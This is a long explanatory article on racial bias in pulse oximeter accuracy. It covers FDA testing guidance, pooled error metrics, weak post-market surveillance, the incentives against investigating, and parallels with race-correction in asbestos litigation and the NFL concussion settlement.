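The guidance seems to have improved reporting more than testing, since manufacturers recorded skin colour more often but tested no more people. The leaflet that came with Moran-Thomas's oximeter did not mention dark skin, which was typical.

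### How a pooled score hides a group

Take a test with ten volunteers, eight with light skin and two with dark skin, who all contribute the same number of readings. The oximeter has no bias on light skin and reads 3 points too high on dark skin. Its random error has a standard deviation of 1.5 points for everyone. ARMS squared (bias squared plus standard deviation squared) is 2.25 for light skin and 9 + 2.25 = 11.25 for dark skin. For all ten volunteers together,

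$$\text{ARMS} = \sqrt{0.8 \times 2.25 + 0.2 \times 11.25} = \sqrt{4.05} \approx 2.0$$

The device comfortably passes the 3-point limit overall, but its ARMS for the dark-skinned volunteers alone is the square root of 11.25, or about 3.35, which exceeds the limit.

Recruiting more people with dark skin would not have been enough to expose this error, because the test did not report a separate result for each group. If they made up half of the volunteers, the pooled ARMS would be 2.6, which is still a pass. The device would fail only if they made up more than three-quarters. If two in ten volunteers had dark skin, the oximeter could read up to 5.8 points too high for them before the pooled figure reached the limit.

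Johns Hopkins Medicine reported that, in critically ill patients, an FDA-cleared oximeter had an overall ARMS of 2.75 points, which would pass. The ARMS was 1.97 for patients with lighter skin and 4.15 for those with dark skin. The 95% confidence interval for the last figure is wide, from 2.35 to 5.72, so the device probably failed on dark skin but might not have.

Squaring the errors in ARMS also removes their direction, so a reading 3 points too high counts the same as one 3 points too low, although only the first can hide a shortage of oxygen. This is one reason a separate ARMS for each skin tone would not have fully solved the problem either, as the EXAKT results showed.

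### Why two volunteers are too few

Even if an FDA reviewer had ignored the pooled score and compared the average error on light and dark skin, the result would still have been unreliable. Readings from the same person tend to share the same error, for instance because of the shape of a finger, so a hundred readings from two people provide little information about anyone else.

To see how much this matters, assume that the oximeter's bias varies from person to person within each group with a standard deviation of 1 point. Even with unlimited readings from each volunteer, the standard error of the difference between two dark-skinned and eight light-skinned people would be

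$$\sqrt{\frac{1^2}{2} + \frac{1^2}{8}} \approx 0.8$$

With so few people, the 95% margin of error is about 1.8 points either way. The differences between skin tones in EXAKT were all smaller than that, so a test of this size could easily have missed them all. With 50 people in each group, the margin would be about 0.4 points.

The FDA has acknowledged this limit. It did not recommend that the studies be "statistically powered to detect differences in performance" between demographic groups, according to a passage quoted in *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*. A reviewer who saw no difference between two dark-skinned volunteers and the rest learned very little, but could easily have been reassured.

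It was also unclear who counted as darkly pigmented. Neither the FDA nor the international standard recommended a way to assess skin colour, and every application relied on somebody's judgement. Most manufacturers sorted volunteers into two, three or four categories, such as light, medium and dark, without a standard definition, so a volunteer classed as dark in one laboratory might have been classed as medium in another. One manufacturer used the Fitzpatrick scale, which a dermatologist devised to describe how skin reacts to sunlight. Another used the von Luschan scale, a set of 36 coloured glass tiles that an anthropologist developed and researchers used to classify races.

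Combining results from many applications could have overcome the small number of dark-skinned volunteers in each test. The FDA cleared 109 prescription oximeters from applications it received between March 2013 and the end of 2020. It sampled 50 of these applications, and 22 contained a relevant test on adults. At that rate, the full set would contain about 48 such tests and, with two dark-skinned volunteers in each, nearly 100 in total. Almost all of the applications included individual data. Differences between devices and skin categories would have complicated the analysis, but it could have given a useful estimate of the average error across the industry.

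### What healthy volunteers do not reveal

Testing a larger group of healthy people with strong pulses could still have missed much of the problem. Gudelunas and colleagues tested two widely used hospital oximeters on 146 healthy volunteers: 25 with light skin, 78 with medium skin and 43 with dark skin. They collected 9,763 pairs of readings and recorded the perfusion index, which is the pulsing share of the infrared signal and falls when less blood reaches the finger. They classed an index below 1% as low.

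Gudelunas and colleagues defined a missed diagnosis as the Michigan letter had: a device reading of 92 to 96% when the actual saturation was below 88%. With low perfusion, this happened in 1.1% of cases on light skin, 8.2% on medium skin and 21.1% on dark skin. Low perfusion pushed readings up in all three groups. On medium and dark skin, but not on light skin, the error also grew as oxygen fell. They concluded that dark skin and low perfusion together probably account for the racial differences in hospital records. The percentages depend on which devices were tested, since one of the two missed far more cases than the other.

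These volunteers were healthy, so laboratories could have found the interaction without testing patients. They needed to include people with weak pulses and compare results by skin tone. Instead, the FDA recommended in 2013 that manufacturers check performance at low perfusion with a functional tester, a machine that feeds the oximeter a simulated pulse. This test cannot show how pigment and weak blood flow together affect readings from a real finger.

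Using healthy volunteers for the main test makes sense because lowering someone's oxygen to 70% is an acceptable risk for a healthy adult but would endanger a patient with heart failure. Half of the applications the FDA examined explicitly excluded people with conditions such as high blood pressure or heart disease. But manufacturers can learn how a device performs on patients without lowering their oxygen. For newborns, the FDA already recommended comparing oximeter readings with blood samples that staff could conveniently obtain during care, but it did not require this for adults.

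### How clearance carries old results forward

The FDA's 510(k) process made it less likely that anyone would revisit an old test, because it clears a new device that is shown to be equivalent to an older one. The FDA first cleared pulse oximeters this way in the 1980s, and hundreds of clearances now rest on old designs, according to Healthcare IT News' *The reckoning for racially biased pulse oximeters is coming due*. If the older device reads 2 points too high on dark skin, a new device with the same error is equivalent to it, and nobody has a reason to check whether the older device was accurate for everyone.

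The FDA considers safety and effectiveness as well as similarity to existing devices, and it requires blood comparisons for new optical designs. However, many applications involved no new test on people. When the FDA selected its sample of applications, it set aside 10 of 34 from before the 2013 guidance and 22 of 50 from after it because they needed no clinical data. Manufacturers had made limited changes to their own devices, or changes that did not affect how the oximeter measured oxygen, and could rely on earlier results. Relying on earlier results is sensible for a new casing, but it also means that an old test with no record of skin colour can support a device cleared many years later.

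Clearance does not guarantee that a device will meet the limit in another laboratory. *The performance of 11 fingertip pulse oximeters during hypoxemia* included four models with 510(k) clearance, and only two of them had an ARMS of 3 points or less. Many other oximeters never went through clearance because companies sell them without a prescription for sport or general wellness, and the FDA generally does not review such products before sale. People also use them when they are ill. As of November 2022, the FDA had not cleared any non-prescription oximeter for medical purposes.

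### What outsiders could see

The FDA publishes a short summary of each clearance, which is often the only evidence from the manufacturer that hospitals and researchers can see. Ferryman and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University searched 767 of these summaries for any mention of race, ethnicity or skin tone. Healio's *Diversity in pulse oximeter clearance summaries increases after 2013 FDA guidance* (2025) reports the results.

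| Period | Summaries | Mentioned race, ethnicity or skin tone |
|---|---|---|
| 1996–2012 | 412 | 17 (4.1%) |
| 2013–2015 | 87 | 12 (13.8%) |
| 2016–2024 | 268 | 67 (25%) |

A mention was not necessarily informative. Only 14 summaries referred to the Fitzpatrick scale, 13 of them from 2023 or 2024. Public Citizen's *Testimony regarding pulse oximeters and race/ethnicity* (2024) reports a smaller check by the consumer group, in which nine of the last 19 clearances of 2023 mentioned categories of pigmentation, most often just "light and/or dark".

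The Johns Hopkins study's figures are better evidence of poor disclosure than of poor testing. Sleep Review interpreted the study as evidence that most manufacturers still do not follow the 2013 guidance, which is doubtful because 21 of the 22 later applications in the FDA's own sample gave skin colour categories. The two results are compatible because a summary can omit details that are in the full application, and the Johns Hopkins researchers also counted devices that needed no new clinical test. Poor disclosure still mattered, because outside researchers could not check for a difference between groups if the summary did not say who had taken part.

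### The 2025 draft

In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance that would replace the 2013 version. It had planned to publish the draft in the 2024 fiscal year but missed that target, according to MedTech Dive.

| | 2013 guidance | 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | At least 10 | At least 150 |
| Pairs of readings | At least 200 | At least 3,000 |
| Volunteers with dark skin | Two, or 15% if that is more | At least 25% in the darkest of three groups |
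| Measure of skin colour | None specified | Monk scale and an instrument |
| ARMS for finger clips | Below 3 points | Below 3 points, with 95% confidence |
| Difference in bias between skin tones | No limit | Below 3.5 points at SaO2 of 70–85%, below 1.5 points above 85% |
| Health of volunteers | Healthy | Healthy |
| Accuracy at low perfusion | Simulated signal | Simulated signal suggested |

The Monk scale has ten shades, and staff match a volunteer's forehead to one of them by eye. The three groups consist of shades 1–4, 5–7 and 8–10. As a check on that judgement, staff also use an instrument to measure the lightness of the skin, L*, and its position between blue and yellow, b*. From these they calculate the individual typology angle:

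$$\text{ITA} = \frac{180}{\pi} \arctan\left(\frac{L^* - 50}{b^*}\right)$$

Skin with an L* of 65 and a b* of 15 has an angle of 45°, and skin with an L* of 30 and the same b* has an angle of −53°. The FDA recommends that at least half of the darkest group have an angle of −50° or lower on the forehead, which prevents a manufacturer from filling that group with only its lightest-skinned members. The limits on differences in bias apply both to the three Monk groups and to a 100-degree change in the angle measured where the sensor touches the skin.

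The oximeter in the pooling example would fail this test, because it reads 3 points higher on dark skin and the limit above 85% saturation is 1.5 points. But with a margin of error of 0.4 points, an oximeter with a measured difference of about 1 point could pass. In the earlier example of a patient at 91%, an oximeter that reads 1 point too high misses the alarm 16% of the time, compared with 7% for an unbiased one. A device could therefore pass and still miss more than twice as many alarms on dark skin.

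Lipnick, a co-author of the low-perfusion study, and his colleagues described several limitations of the FDA's 2013 guidance in a medical journal. According to Medical Brief, these were small samples, too few people with dark skin, subjective judgements of skin colour and the use of healthy volunteers alone. The FDA's draft addresses the first three, but the last still applies. The FDA still suggests using a functional tester to check accuracy at low perfusion, even though it writes in the same draft that such testers "are not suitable for evaluating SpO2 accuracy". It also recommends that manufacturers report how strong the volunteers' pulses were, so a reviewer could at least see whether anyone with a weak pulse took part.

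Other critics thought the draft asked for too much, or for something different from what other countries would require. *Stakeholders* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports that commenters wanted the FDA to align the draft with the coming revision of the international standard and to justify the larger sample. The concern about cost is reasonable, since 150 volunteers is more than 12 times the usual number and each needs a catheter in an artery. But a test of 12 people cannot reliably detect a difference of 1 or 2 points, however carefully a laboratory runs it. The FDA chose 150 to give a manufacturer whose device meets the criteria a good chance of proving it.

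The draft would take longer to affect devices already in use. The FDA recommends that manufacturers test these devices for differences in performance between skin tones and submit the results in new 510(k) applications. It also plans to publish a list of oximeters whose labels state that they perform similarly across skin tones. Like the 2013 version, the final guidance would not be legally binding.

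The international standard changed first. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published the third edition, *Medical electrical equipment* (2026), in April 2026, and ISS, the Serbian standards institute, records that the 2017 edition was withdrawn on 10 April. DIN, the German standards institute, gives a contents list for the revision that includes an annex on sample size and "pigmentation differential bias", the difference in bias between skin tones. The annex is labelled informative, which means that it offers guidance but sets no requirements.

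In the United States, the draft has moved slowly. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* left it off both of the agency's priority lists and included it only among documents still under construction. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the FDA made finalising the draft a second-tier priority for the 2027 fiscal year, which means the agency will publish it if resources permit. Until the draft is finalised, the 2013 guidance remains in place, and a manufacturer can still follow it by including only two dark-skinned volunteers in its study.

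## Why did monitoring after approval not catch it?

Approval tests included so few dark-skinned volunteers that the oximeters' error was likely to reach hospitals unnoticed. Once a device is on sale, the US relies mainly on passive surveillance, which finds faults only if someone notices and reports them. The FDA later searched almost 24 years of oximeter reports and found only six that mentioned the patient's race or skin colour. Yet hospitals had stored oximeter readings and blood results for years, and comparing several hundred matched pairs from each group could have revealed the difference.

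### Who has to report a faulty device

The FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements* sets out different duties for manufacturers, importers and hospitals.

| Who learns of the problem | Death | Serious injury | Malfunction that could cause either if it happened again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Tells the FDA within 30 days | Tells the FDA within 30 days | Tells the FDA within 30 days |
| Importer | Tells the FDA and the manufacturer within 30 days | Tells the FDA and the manufacturer within 30 days | Tells the manufacturer within 30 days |
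| Hospital | Tells the FDA and the manufacturer within 10 working days | Tells the manufacturer within 10 working days | No duty to report |
| Individual doctor, nurse or patient | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary |

Manufacturers have only five working days to report a problem that needs urgent action to protect the public. The rules for hospitals also cover nursing homes and outpatient clinics, but not doctors' offices. A hospital whose oximeter reads too high has no duty to tell anyone unless staff suspect that the device contributed to a death or serious injury. If staff complain to the manufacturer anyway, the company must assess the complaint and decide whether the rules require a report.

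The FDA receives more than two million medical device reports each year, according to its *Medical Device Reporting (MDR)*. The public can search most of them in a database called MAUDE, where a record typically includes the device model, codes for what went wrong, and a written account of the event. The FDA's *MDR Data Files* explains that a hospital, a distributor, the manufacturer and someone reporting voluntarily can each file a report on the same event, so four records may describe only one event.

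Manufacturers submit more than 95% of the reports, according to RAPS, a professional society for people who work in regulation. RAPS also describes a study in which nearly 30% of reports were late or lacked the dates needed to tell. Delays of weeks or months matter when a device is killing people, but they cannot explain why the oximeter problem lasted for decades.

In March 2026 the FDA announced that a single platform would replace MAUDE and its other report databases by the end of May. The platform publishes reports sooner and makes them easier to search, but it still depends on people to submit them.

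### The FDA's search of oximeter reports

For its 2024 briefing, the FDA retrieved all 12,248 reports on prescription oximeters that it had received between January 2000 and 25 October 2023. Of these, 91.5% were for malfunctions, 4.4% for serious injuries and 2.5% for deaths.

Staff read only 681 of these reports for the search. They read the 305 death reports and the 381 that contained the word "skin", with five reports in both sets.

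| Finding | Reports |
|---|---|
| Possibly concerned an inaccurate reading | 101 |
| Of those 101: | |
| Gave too little information to explain the error | 85 |
| Said the device kept showing readings after the patient had died | 16 |
| Mentioned that the patient was African American | 3 |
| Mentioned skin pigmentation | 3 |
| Mentioned poor blood flow | 2 |

All three reports about African American patients concerned deaths, and none gave enough detail to show whether the oximeter had met its accuracy specification. The three reports that mentioned pigmentation were malfunction reports. One described "dark skin", one "light brown skin" and one "light skin".

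The true number of reports about inaccurate readings is probably higher than 101, because staff did not read the other 94% of reports for this purpose. Suppose a nurse had reported that an oximeter showed 95% for a Black patient whose blood sample showed 86%. If the patient survived and the report did not contain the word "skin", the search would have missed it. The search could also have missed some deaths. In a review of 1,000 reports of patient deaths that software had picked out of MAUDE, 23% were labeled as something other than death, according to MedTech Dive.

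A wider search might have found more cases, but the reports that were found were seldom informative. Publicity does not seem to have improved reporting either. In the 14 months after August 2022, when an earlier FDA search ended, the total grew by 535 reports. Only two more reports possibly concerned inaccurate readings, and none of the added reports mentioned race or pigmentation. By then the FDA had already publicly warned doctors about the problem.

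Some reporters noticed readings that were too high. In the earlier search, the 99 reports of possibly inaccurate readings carried the code for high readings 25 times and the code for low readings 8 times. Errors from skin pigment would produce this pattern, but so would a tendency to report errors mainly after a patient was harmed, and the code for death appeared 53 times.

### Why users reported broken displays and not biased readings

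The number of oximeter reports peaked at 2,086 in 2015, the year of two recalls. Covidien recalled 317,257 units because parts of the numbers on the display could go missing. Masimo recalled 3,476 because a manufacturing error could cause sensors to give inaccurate readings or none at all. It is unclear how much the reports led to the recalls and how much the reverse happened, since the annual count had already more than doubled in 2014.

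Users notice some faults, and an engineer can confirm them by examining the device. But if an oximeter reads too high only on dark skin, an engineer with light skin who tries it on may find nothing wrong.

Staff need an arterial blood sample to recognise the error, and they rarely have one. *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients* (Valbuena, Seelye and colleagues, 2022) covers patients outside intensive care in the hospitals of the Veterans Health Administration, which treats former members of the US armed forces. For every 1,000 patient days with an oximeter reading, staff recorded an arterial saturation only 1.7 times for white patients and 1.5 times for Black patients. Of the roughly 54 million oximeter readings of 92% or more for these two groups, about 24,000, or one in 2,250, had a blood result from within ten minutes.

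Even staff who had a blood sample to compare would have struggled to see a pattern. When the oximeter read 92% or more, the blood sample showed a saturation below 88% in 15.6% of paired readings from white patients and 19.6% of those from Black patients. A doctor who checked 20 such readings in each group would expect about three failures among white patients and four among Black patients. Each failure would look like the result of a badly placed sensor or a cold finger, which was sometimes the real cause.

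A manufacturer that received a complaint could also reasonably conclude that the device was working as designed. An oximeter with no bias and an ARMS of 3 points is off by more than 4 points in about 18% of readings, so a single large error is compatible with the specification. The subgroup failure is a difference between two error rates, which nobody can observe from one incident.

Comparing many reports might have revealed the difference if the reports had identified the patients' groups, but most did not. For years the FDA withheld demographic details from the public records, partly out of concern that the details could identify patients. It has since added age, weight, ethnicity and race to the search results, but not skin tone. A field does not appear if the reporter left it blank, according to the FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database*. Missing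 information is a wider problem in device reports. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* also found it in 943 reports on AI devices.

Even complete records would have lacked a denominator, the number of times people used the device. Suppose a manufacturer receives 100 reports of readings that were too high, 30 about Black patients and 70 about white patients. The reported error is about three times as common among Black patients as among white patients if Black patients account for 12% of all use, but less common among them if they account for 40%. The manufacturer cannot tell which is the case from the reports alone. The number of reports also reveals little about total use. In 2020, when the pandemic increased purchases and use of oximeters, the FDA received 428 reports, the fewest since 2012.

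Oximeters probably failed far more often than people reported. Valbuena and colleagues estimated that oximeters in the veterans' hospitals missed 573,000 more cases of low oxygen between 2013 and 2019 than they would have if they had worked as well for Black patients as for white patients. The estimate counts readings, so one patient can appear many times. It also assumes that oximeters were wrong as often when nobody took a blood sample as when somebody did. Doctors tend to order blood samples when they are worried, so the true figure is probably lower. But even a hundredth of the estimate would be more than 5,000 missed cases in one hospital system.

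### The evidence in hospital records

The FDA could have acted without waiting for reports. In *Outrage of the Month*, a column for the consumer group Public Citizen, Carome (2022) lists studies from 1991, 2005 and 2007 and argues that the agency should have acted decades ago. Hospital records could also have shown how much the error mattered in ordinary care.

Finding the difference did not require a huge dataset. To detect a difference between two rates, $p_1$ and $p_2$, a researcher needs about this many readings in each group:

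$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times [p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when the true rates are equal. The 0.84 gives the researcher an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. With the Michigan letter's rates of 11.7% for Black patients and 3.6% for white patients,

$$n = \frac{7.84 \times (0.103 + 0.035)}{0.081^2} \approx 165$$

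This calculation assumes that every reading is independent, as if each came from a different patient. In practice, staff take repeated samples from the same people, and someone whose first reading was too high is likely to have another. If each patient contributes m readings and the correlation between one patient's results is ρ, the researcher must multiply n by the design effect:

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

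With five readings per patient and a correlation of 0.4, the design effect is 2.6, and the requirement rises from 165 to about 430 readings per group. Five readings per patient is realistic, since *BOLD* (Matos, Struja and colleagues, 2024), a dataset of oximeter and blood readings from American intensive care units, has an average of 4.5 to 5.1 pairs per patient, depending on the racial group. The confidence intervals in the Michigan letter imply design effects of roughly 2 to 5, so the requirement could have exceeded 800 readings per group.

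Mistimed samples further increase the number of readings needed, because some apparent missed cases are then real changes in the patient. Suppose this adds 5 percentage points to both groups' rates, making them 16.7% and 8.6%. The difference is still 8.1 points, but random variation is larger, so the requirement rises from 165 to 260 independent readings, or about 680 with a design effect of 2.6.

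The size of the difference matters even more. In the veterans' hospitals it was only 4 points, and by the same formula, detecting it would take about 1,400 independent readings per group, or 3,700 with a design effect of 2.6. Valbuena and colleagues had 5,852 relevant pairs from Black patients and 18,157 from white patients. Mistiming does not seem to explain the gap, which after adjustment was 4.0 points for pairs taken up to ten minutes apart, 3.7 for those within five minutes and 4.6 within two.

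Some hospitals could have gathered enough data on their own, but not all. Michigan collected 749 readings of 92 to 96% from Black patients in seven months of 2020, when covid-19 had increased the number of people on oxygen. Matos and colleagues kept one pair per hospital stay, and only 740 pairs from a Boston hospital's records for 2001 to 2012 met their criteria, including 42 from Black patients. Their records from many hospitals in 2014 and 2015 supplied 43,438 pairs, including 4,405 from Black patients. The difference would therefore have been hard to measure in Boston alone in the early 2000s, but by 2015 the pooled records held more than enough data.

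Researchers would still have had to consider which patients had blood samples taken. Valbuena and colleagues found that staff sampled Black patients slightly less often. Falsely high readings could contribute to this difference, because a doctor reassured by one might not order a blood test. There would then be fewer samples that could reveal the error.

### Active surveillance of drugs and devices

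Somebody has to be responsible for analysing such records regularly. In 2007 Congress required the FDA to build an active surveillance system for drugs, and in 2012 it extended the requirement to devices, according to *FDA Has Begun Building an Active Postmarket Surveillance System* (2024) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress.

The drug system, Sentinel, uses patient records that insurers and health systems keep themselves but arrange in a common format. The FDA sends them a question, each organisation runs the same analysis on its own data, and the FDA combines the totals. Because the records include people who took a drug without trouble, Sentinel supplies the missing denominator. In 2012, the FDA used a pilot version to investigate many reports of bleeding in people taking the blood thinner dabigatran. Bleeding did not appear to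 be more common with dabigatran than with warfarin, the older alternative.

This approach suits drugs because a pharmacy claim identifies the product and a diagnosis code identifies a bleed. Similar methods work for some implants, and the GAO describes how Kaiser Permanente, a US health system, has used registries and patient records to find devices with unusually high rates of repeat surgery. Oximeters leave much less of a record. Insurers do not receive a separate claim each time a nurse clips one to a finger, and no diagnosis code exists for low oxygen that nobody noticed. A surveillance system would need the oximeter readings, the blood results and the exact time of each.

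Monitoring would also need to identify which oximeter produced the reading. Manufacturers must put a unique identifier on most devices, but the FDA cannot make hospitals copy it into patients' records. Federal certification rules require records software to have a field for the identifier only for implants. EXAKT found that some oximeter models missed low oxygen much more often than others. Without knowing the model, an analyst could show that oximeters in general were failing one group but could not tell a hospital which ones to replace.

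The FDA's system for monitoring devices is years behind Sentinel. The agency funded a coordinating centre, NESTcc, in 2016, and the centre had a working data network by July 2021. The FDA then planned to start monitoring two types of device by December 2024, using records covering at least 10 million patients. One was the duodenoscope, a flexible tube for examining the small intestine, which had a known problem with infections. The other was equipment for removing gallbladders, such as surgical robots, because its use is relatively easy to find in records and claims. By April 2024, NESTcc and its contractor had approached 14 organisations for data and secured one. NESTcc's *Active Surveillance Update* (2024), posted that December, still described the monitoring of two devices as a plan.

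Part of the difficulty is a lack of money. FDA officials told the GAO that the system would cost about $8 million a year and that they planned to spend $5 million of the agency's existing budget on it. The FDA was spending about $37 million a year to run its databases of submitted reports, although those also cover drugs, food and tobacco. The agency hoped to add four devices a year to the system in 2025 and 2026. At that pace, it could take a long time to add a device that nobody suspects of a problem.

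### What a missing skin-tone field would still have prevented

Hospital records usually include race but not skin colour, which makes differences in accuracy harder to detect and measure. But the Michigan researchers found a difference using race, so the lack of skin colour data does not excuse the failure to look.

Suppose an oximeter misses low oxygen in 12% of readings on dark skin and 4% on light skin. Suppose also that people with dark skin account for 70% of readings from patients recorded as Black and 5% of readings from patients recorded as white. An analyst who compares patients by recorded race will find miss rates of 9.6% and 4.4%. The gap shrinks from 8 points to about 5, and the number of independent readings needed per group to detect it rises from about 180 to 370. The analyst cannot simply scale the result up, because comparing by race can also exaggerate the effect of skin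 colour.

The problem is worse for groups whose members vary widely in skin tone. In the veterans' hospitals, oximeters missed low oxygen in 16.2% of reassuring readings from Hispanic patients, almost the same rate as for white patients, although a difference appeared after statistical adjustment. *Clinical Outcomes Associated With Overestimation of Oxygen Saturation by Pulse Oximetry*, a study of covid-19 patients, found a much larger gap, with at least one missed case in 20.9% of Hispanic patients and 13.0% of white patients. The studies counted cases differently and included different patients and hospitals. Without skin measurements, nobody can tell how much of the disagreement came from skin colour.

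In the databases that Matos and colleagues combined, staff recorded race and Hispanic ethnicity as a single choice, so a Black Hispanic patient could appear under either label. A surveillance system based on these records could have warned doctors that oximeters were less reliable for Black patients, but it could not have identified dark-skinned patients under other labels or shown how the error varied with skin tone. Matos and colleagues recommend that hospitals record skin tone at admission. The FDA has also paid for studies that measure skin colour directly, including one in children.

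## Who had a reason to look, and who had a reason not to?

Hospital records could have exposed the oximeters' error years earlier, but few of the people able to analyse the records stood to gain from doing so. A manufacturer that investigated risked having to print a warning that its competitors did not, and the patients with the most at stake could not see the error. People challenged racial norms sooner when money depended on them and the side that stood to lose could read the rules, as in an asbestos lawsuit in Baltimore and the National Football League's concussion settlement.

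### What each party stood to gain or lose

To find out whether an oximeter works equally well on dark skin, a manufacturer has to pay for a larger study. The study makes commercial sense only if

$$(1-p)G > C + pL$$

where C is its cost, p is the chance that it finds a gap, L is the profit lost to a warning label, and G is the profit gained by showing that there is no gap. Suppose that the study costs $1 million, the chance of finding a gap is one half, and a warning would cost $4 million. G would have to exceed $6 million. For most of the oximeter's history G was probably close to zero, because buyers could not compare brands on dark skin and so could not reward the better ones.

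Buyers favoured smaller, cheaper oximeters. Liao and Carbonell write in *Materialized Oppression in Medical Tools and Technologies* that Hewlett-Packard's ear oximeter fell out of favour after the company left the medical device business. They conclude that many oximeters in use today are more biased than a technology available fifty years ago.

A general warning can make testing more attractive. After the FDA warned about oximeters in 2021, a company that found a gap in its own device risked less damage to its reputation. If L falls to zero in the example, G needs to exceed only $2 million.

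The FDA had reasons to leave oximeters alone. Liao and Carbonell cite an estimate that deaths from anaesthesia fell by 90% when hospitals introduced the devices. Other safety measures arrived in the same years, so oximeters may not explain the whole drop, but no regulator would want to make such a useful tool scarce or expensive. The agency could also rely on its earlier clearances, and its 2013 testing recommendations were not binding.

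Even after the problem became public, stricter testing had to compete with the FDA's other work. MedTech Dive reports that in February 2024 the FDA's advisers supported raising the minimum number of volunteers from 10 to at least 24 and holding non-prescription oximeters to the same requirements as prescription ones. The FDA has still not issued the final guidance. Taylor writes that the agency's top priorities for the 2027 fiscal year include guidance on AI-enabled devices and surgical robots.

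A hospital choosing between oximeters could see each model's price and its accuracy pooled across skin tones, but seldom its accuracy on dark skin. The hospital could have analysed its own records, but only for models it had already bought. If the results were bad, it would have had to pay for replacements and face awkward questions about past patients.

Researchers had more reason to look, and several did. But their studies were small and appeared mainly in specialist journals. Readers of those journals often work in operating theatres and intensive care, where staff can check an oximeter reading against arterial blood. The findings mattered more to family doctors and patients at home, who have only the oximeter.

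A patient sent home with a falsely reassuring reading gets no sign that it was wrong. If that patient later dies, the family can rarely prove that the oximeter was at fault, because nobody took a blood sample at the time. A pattern across many patients is easier to notice. Roots Community Health, a non-profit clinic in Oakland, California, treats mostly Black patients. It says its leaders saw during the pandemic that African Americans in the surrounding county were dying of covid-19 at twice the rate of white people, and began to search for causes.

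### The Baltimore asbestos case

In 1992 the circuit court in Baltimore had thousands of asbestos claims to manage. It put people with more advanced illness on an active docket, and the others got no trial date until they qualified for that docket (Rooney, *Fiscal Note, Senate Bill 301*, 2000). Under Judge Joseph Kaplan's guidelines, lung test results "shall be corrected for race or ethnic origin as appropriate" (quoted in *Owens Corning Fails to Block Some Blacks From Asbestos Suit*, Los Angeles Times, 1999).

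In early 1999 Owens Corning, a former asbestos manufacturer, asked the court to apply race correction when deciding which Black claimants belonged on the active docket. Suppose a claimant qualifies with a lung volume below 80% of the predicted value. A man with an uncorrected prediction of 5.0 litres would qualify below 4.0 litres. A 15% correction would lower his predicted value to 4.25 litres and the limit to 3.4 litres. If his measured volume were 3.7 litres, he would qualify without the correction, but with it he would have to lose another 0.3 litres before he could get a trial date.

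Owens Corning had a large financial interest in who qualified. The previous December it had announced a $1.2 billion settlement of about 176,000 cases, or roughly $6,800 each, and more than 12,000 asbestos cases were pending in Baltimore. But it had not invented the norm. Braun notes that the company's request was consistent with the American Thoracic Society's guidelines, and describes race correction as the product of "mostly well-intentioned scientists". A lawyer for the claimants said that Owens Corning was the only one of more than 20 asbestos makers in the litigation to raise the issue.

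On 25 March 1999, after hearing medical experts from both sides, Kaplan refused the request and reversed his own guideline. He saw no reason to use different medical standards for Black and white claimants.

His ruling did not bind other courts or doctors. Four state senators proposed a ban on race correction in scheduling asbestos trials, but the bill was withdrawn on 7 March 2000, six days after its hearing (Maryland General Assembly, *Senate Bill 301*, 2000). The Baltimore court had already told legislative staff that it did not apply the correction. Lung specialists' official recommendation to stop using race-specific equations came 24 years after the ruling. Braun told Orenstein (2013) that this lawsuit drew her to the subject.

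Compensation claims have also encouraged researchers to explain white workers' lung function by race. Liao and Carbonell describe a British research unit that was set up to help settle coal miners' claims in South Wales. Its researchers suggested that a "Welsh racial factor" might explain the miners' poor results, but eventually dropped the idea. If they had corrected the results for this factor, the correction would have hidden some of the damage from coal dust in the same way.

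### Race-norming in the NFL settlement

In 2015 the National Football League (NFL) settled lawsuits accusing it of hiding what it knew about the dangers of repeated concussions. Retired players with dementia could claim compensation, and doctors compared their cognitive test scores with a norm. According to *Judge approves plan between NFL, players to eliminate racial bias* (Dale, 2022), neurologists had developed one norm for Black people and another for everyone else in the 1990s, as a crude way to allow for social and economic background. Experts told Dale that nobody had meant these norms to decide payouts.

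The norm for Black players assumed a lower starting point, so they had to score worse to show a decline. For example, if payment required a score 1.5 standard deviations below the norm, and the norm for Black players was half a standard deviation lower, a Black player would have to score 2 standard deviations below the norm for everyone else. A lower norm might prevent a false diagnosis when a clinic tests someone who had a poor education, but in the settlement it denied money to players who would have qualified with the same score if they were white.

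The league had a financial reason to accept this scoring. The players' lawyers had reason to question it, because more than 60% of living retired players are Black, but they accepted it too. Chris Seeger, the lead lawyer for nearly 20,000 retired players, later apologised for initially failing to see the scope of the bias, as the Associated Press reported in *More Black NFL retirees win dementia cases in rescored tests* (2022). The issue became public in 2020, when two former players, Kevin Henry and Najeh Davenport, sued.

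Judge Anita Brody dismissed their lawsuit but ordered the parties to address the problem. They agreed in October 2021 to stop using race, and Brody gave final approval on 4 March 2022, according to Bloomberg Law's *NFL Settlement of Race-Norming Claims Gets Final Approval* (2022). The settlement's administrator then had the tests of 646 Black players rescored. Of these players, 61 now qualified as having early to moderate dementia, with average awards above $600,000. Nearly 250 more had milder dementia and could get up to $35,000 each for further testing and treatment. Together these awards are worth roughly $45 million.

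Nearly half of the rescored players now qualified, but that share does not apply to all Black retirees. The first players rescored were men who had met the other requirements and would have qualified if they had been white. Thousands of others could ask for rescoring or a new test, but they were less likely to qualify.

### Three explanations for the delay

The philosophers Liao and Carbonell attribute the failures to unjust social structures built into tools. They distinguish a device that is merely biased from one that "materialises oppression". A chainsaw that is more dangerous for left-handed people is biased but not oppressive, because left-handed people are not an oppressed group. A device is oppressive when its bias runs in the same direction as an existing injustice, results from it and helps to continue it, whether or not anyone intends this.

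This account explains why tools that work in quite different ways disadvantage the same people. The oximeter fails because its designers did not consider skin colour, and the spirometer fails because its designers deliberately factored in race. It also explains why so many researchers accepted lower lung function in Black people as natural. It explains less well why Hewlett-Packard's engineers, working in the same society, calibrated their device on a wide range of skin colours, or why some current oximeters perform so much worse than others.

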